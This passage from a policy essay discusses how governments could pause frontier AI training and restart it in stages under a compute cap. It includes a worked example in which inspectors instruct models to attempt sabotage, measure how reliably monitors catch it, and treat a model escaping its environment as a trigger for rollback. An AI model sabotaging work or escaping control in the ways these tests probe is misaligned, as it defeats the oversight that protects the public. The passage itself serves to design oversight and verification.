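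Negotiators could reduce these problems by forbidding withdrawal for the first few years, as the Washington Naval Treaty did. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. Negotiators could also choose a milder default than expiry, so that a government would gain little by refusing every proposal.

#### If a non-member catches up

The withdrawal clause is meant to let a member leave if a non-member threatens to overtake it, but leaving is a poor remedy. The departing member would also start racing the other members, and inspections would end just when everyone needed them.

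Under the London Naval Treaty of 1930, Britain, Japan or the United States could exceed its limits if new ships built by an outside power threatened its security. It first had to tell the other two how much it would build and why, and they could then expand in proportion. Under a similar clause for AI, members would raise their caps together and keep the inspections. The least careful country would still be setting the pace, so members would first want to try sanctions or an offer of membership. They would also need good evidence of what the outsider was building, because a member eager to restart would have reason to exaggerate it.

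### A cap that rises every day

Under one proposal, governments would raise the cap slightly every day on a schedule fixed in advance, so no restart date would be needed. To reach 64 times its original level in three years, the cap would have to rise by about 0.38 percent a day.

Scher and colleagues assume that better training methods make compute three times as effective each year. At that rate, the cap would have to fall by about 0.3 percent a day to keep capability constant. If the cap instead quadrupled every year, the effective compute developers could use to train a model would grow twelvefold a year. The proposal therefore includes a fast procedure for lowering the cap after a discovery, in which a neutral international board of experts votes on the change. A developer could exceed the cap only if a large majority of the board and all the member governments approved.

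It would matter how often members checked for discoveries that let developers do more with the same compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to revise compute limits at intervals ranging from a couple of months to a year. If efficiency tripled each year, an unchanged cap would become three times as permissive in a year, but only about 1.2 times as permissive in two months.

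A daily schedule gives developers no single date to stockpile for and prevents a sudden jump at the end of the pause. But, as with fixed compute shares, development speeds up whether or not anyone has learned how to make AI safer.

### An interim deal

Other advocates of pacing worry more about how quickly governments could begin a pause than about how it would end. A 2026 proposal describes a scenario in which an American president suddenly becomes alarmed about superintelligence. After two to four weeks of emergency talks, the United States and China would agree on an interim deal lasting about three months. It would rely on methods that governments already trust, such as spying, satellite surveillance and inspections at the few data centres large enough for the most dangerous training. The two countries would use the time to develop better verification and negotiate a durable agreement.

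Three months is very short compared with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which took about three years to negotiate and almost two more to come into force. The proposal raises but does not answer the question of who would end the pause, and how to keep that decision away from people who would gain from a restart or from a permanent pause.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement in 1972 that limited their long-range missile launchers for five years, unless a fuller agreement replaced it sooner. No fuller agreement was in force when the five years ended in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep observing the limits. An AI agreement might also outlast its deadline if both sides still wanted it, but a government that expected to gain from a restart might be less willing to keep observing it.

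Governments could combine the two ideas. If an interim deal expired without a successor, the cap could start rising daily. At 0.38 percent a day, it would be about 41 percent higher after three months. Neither country would gain much by walking away from the talks, and the pause would not be endless if the talks dragged on.

In late 2026 the American and Chinese governments were not close to such a deal. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to hold talks by November. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in China, the American treasury secretary described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included it.

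### A staged restart, worked through

A hypothetical plan might combine these elements as follows. Member governments raise the cap in three year-long stages, to 4, 16 and then 64 times its level during the pause. In each stage, developers have three months to train models under the new cap, and the members then test them for three months. For the last six months, the holding period, selected customers may use the models inside monitored data centres while everyone watches for problems.

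| Stage | Starts in month | Cap | Sabotage attempts that monitors must catch in a row | Cap after a return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 59 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 299 | 4 |
| 3 | 24 | 64 | 2,995 | 16 |

#### The tests

For the sabotage test, inspectors instruct a model to sabotage its work, as OpenAI did with Astra. If monitors caught only 95 percent of such attempts, the chance that they would catch 59 in a row is

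$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.05.$$

Catching 59 attempts in a row is therefore good evidence that they catch more than 95 percent. The figures for the later stages correspond to catch rates of 99 and 99.9 percent, which are higher because a stronger model could do more damage with a single success. The first test could allow one miss, but inspectors would then need 93 attempts in total for the same confidence. The result applies only to the kinds of sabotage that inspectors think of, and only if the model tries as hard in the test as it would in a real attempt.

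Each developer would also register a forecast of the new model's abilities before training it. Finally, outside teams would try to steal the model, help it escape, and get it to assist with weapons. Some of these attempts should continue through the holding period, since the safeguards in Finke's example failed only when many more people attacked them.

#### The trigger for a return

At any stage, any of these events would start a return to the previous cap:

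- A model leaves its permitted environment, or somebody steals it.
- A model's abilities go well beyond the registered forecast.
- The monitors fail a surprise repeat of the sabotage test.
- A member refuses an inspection.

Developers would immediately switch off the models that exceeded the previous cap. Customers would go back to the previous stage's models, which developers would have to keep working. The new organisation would have seven days to confirm that the event had occurred. If it confirmed this, the lower cap would take effect unless all the member governments voted to keep the higher one. This works like the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran but is much faster.

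#### What the cap has to count

The compute limit would need to count all the compute that went into a model. Otherwise a developer could train a model up to the cap, then keep training it in further runs that each stay within the cap. Four runs at a cap of 4 would add up to 16, the level of the next stage. The limit should also count the compute that went into any older model that produced training data.

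The members would also have to adjust the cap for better training methods. If these methods tripled what a given amount of compute could achieve each year, a cap of 16 in month 12 would be equivalent to 48 at the start of the plan, and a cap of 64 in month 24 would be equivalent to 576. To raise equivalent compute 64-fold over the two years, the members would have to raise the actual cap only about sevenfold. They could estimate the adjustment by regularly training small reference models with the best known methods, though this would miss gains from methods that help only at large scale.

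#### Who decides, and who has to prove what

A developer that wanted the next increase would submit a safety case to the new organisation. The organisation's staff would check the evidence, repeat the most important tests and publish a verdict on whether the developer had met the conditions. The member governments would then vote. Keeping the tests separate from the vote would make it harder for a government to present a political objection as a technical one.

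Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should provide affirmative evidence of safety. Luca Righetti instead assumes policymakers will need proof of danger before they intervene, and wants tests that would convince them, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon.

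The staged plan sets a different burden of proof for each decision. A developer that asks for a higher cap must show that it met the conditions. A member that asks to return to the lower cap must show only that one of the listed events happened, because waiting for proof of a catastrophe would make it too late to prevent one. After that, anyone who wants to keep the higher cap must persuade all the governments.

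The British AI Security Institute has acknowledged that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, so the safety case should cover only a single fourfold increase, with the plan's restrictions on use in place.

#### What the stages can and cannot reveal

Suppose a model trained at a cap of 64 would be dangerous, and each earlier stage has a 50 percent chance of revealing a warning sign. Governments that went straight to 64 would get no warning before the dangerous model existed. With two earlier stages, the chance of a warning would be 75 percent. It would be closer to 50 percent if both stages used the same flawed tests, and zero if no sign of the danger appeared at lower levels. If researchers expected such abrupt changes, the members should choose steps smaller than fourfold.

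#### If the governments disagree

The plan also needs a rule for a split vote. Suppose the United States and China hold the deciding votes, and each approves a justified increase with probability 0.9. The chance that both approve all three increases is $0.9^6$, or about 53 percent, so nearly half the time at least one government would block a justified increase.

To keep the pause from becoming indefinite, the agreement could require a government that votes no to name the condition that the developer has failed. The organisation would have three months to investigate, and if it confirmed the failure, the cap would stay where it was. If it found no failure and the governments still disagreed, the cap would double instead of quadrupling, and the stage would start again with tests at the new level. The cautious government would get a smaller step and another year of evidence, and the other government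 would have less reason to leave the agreement.
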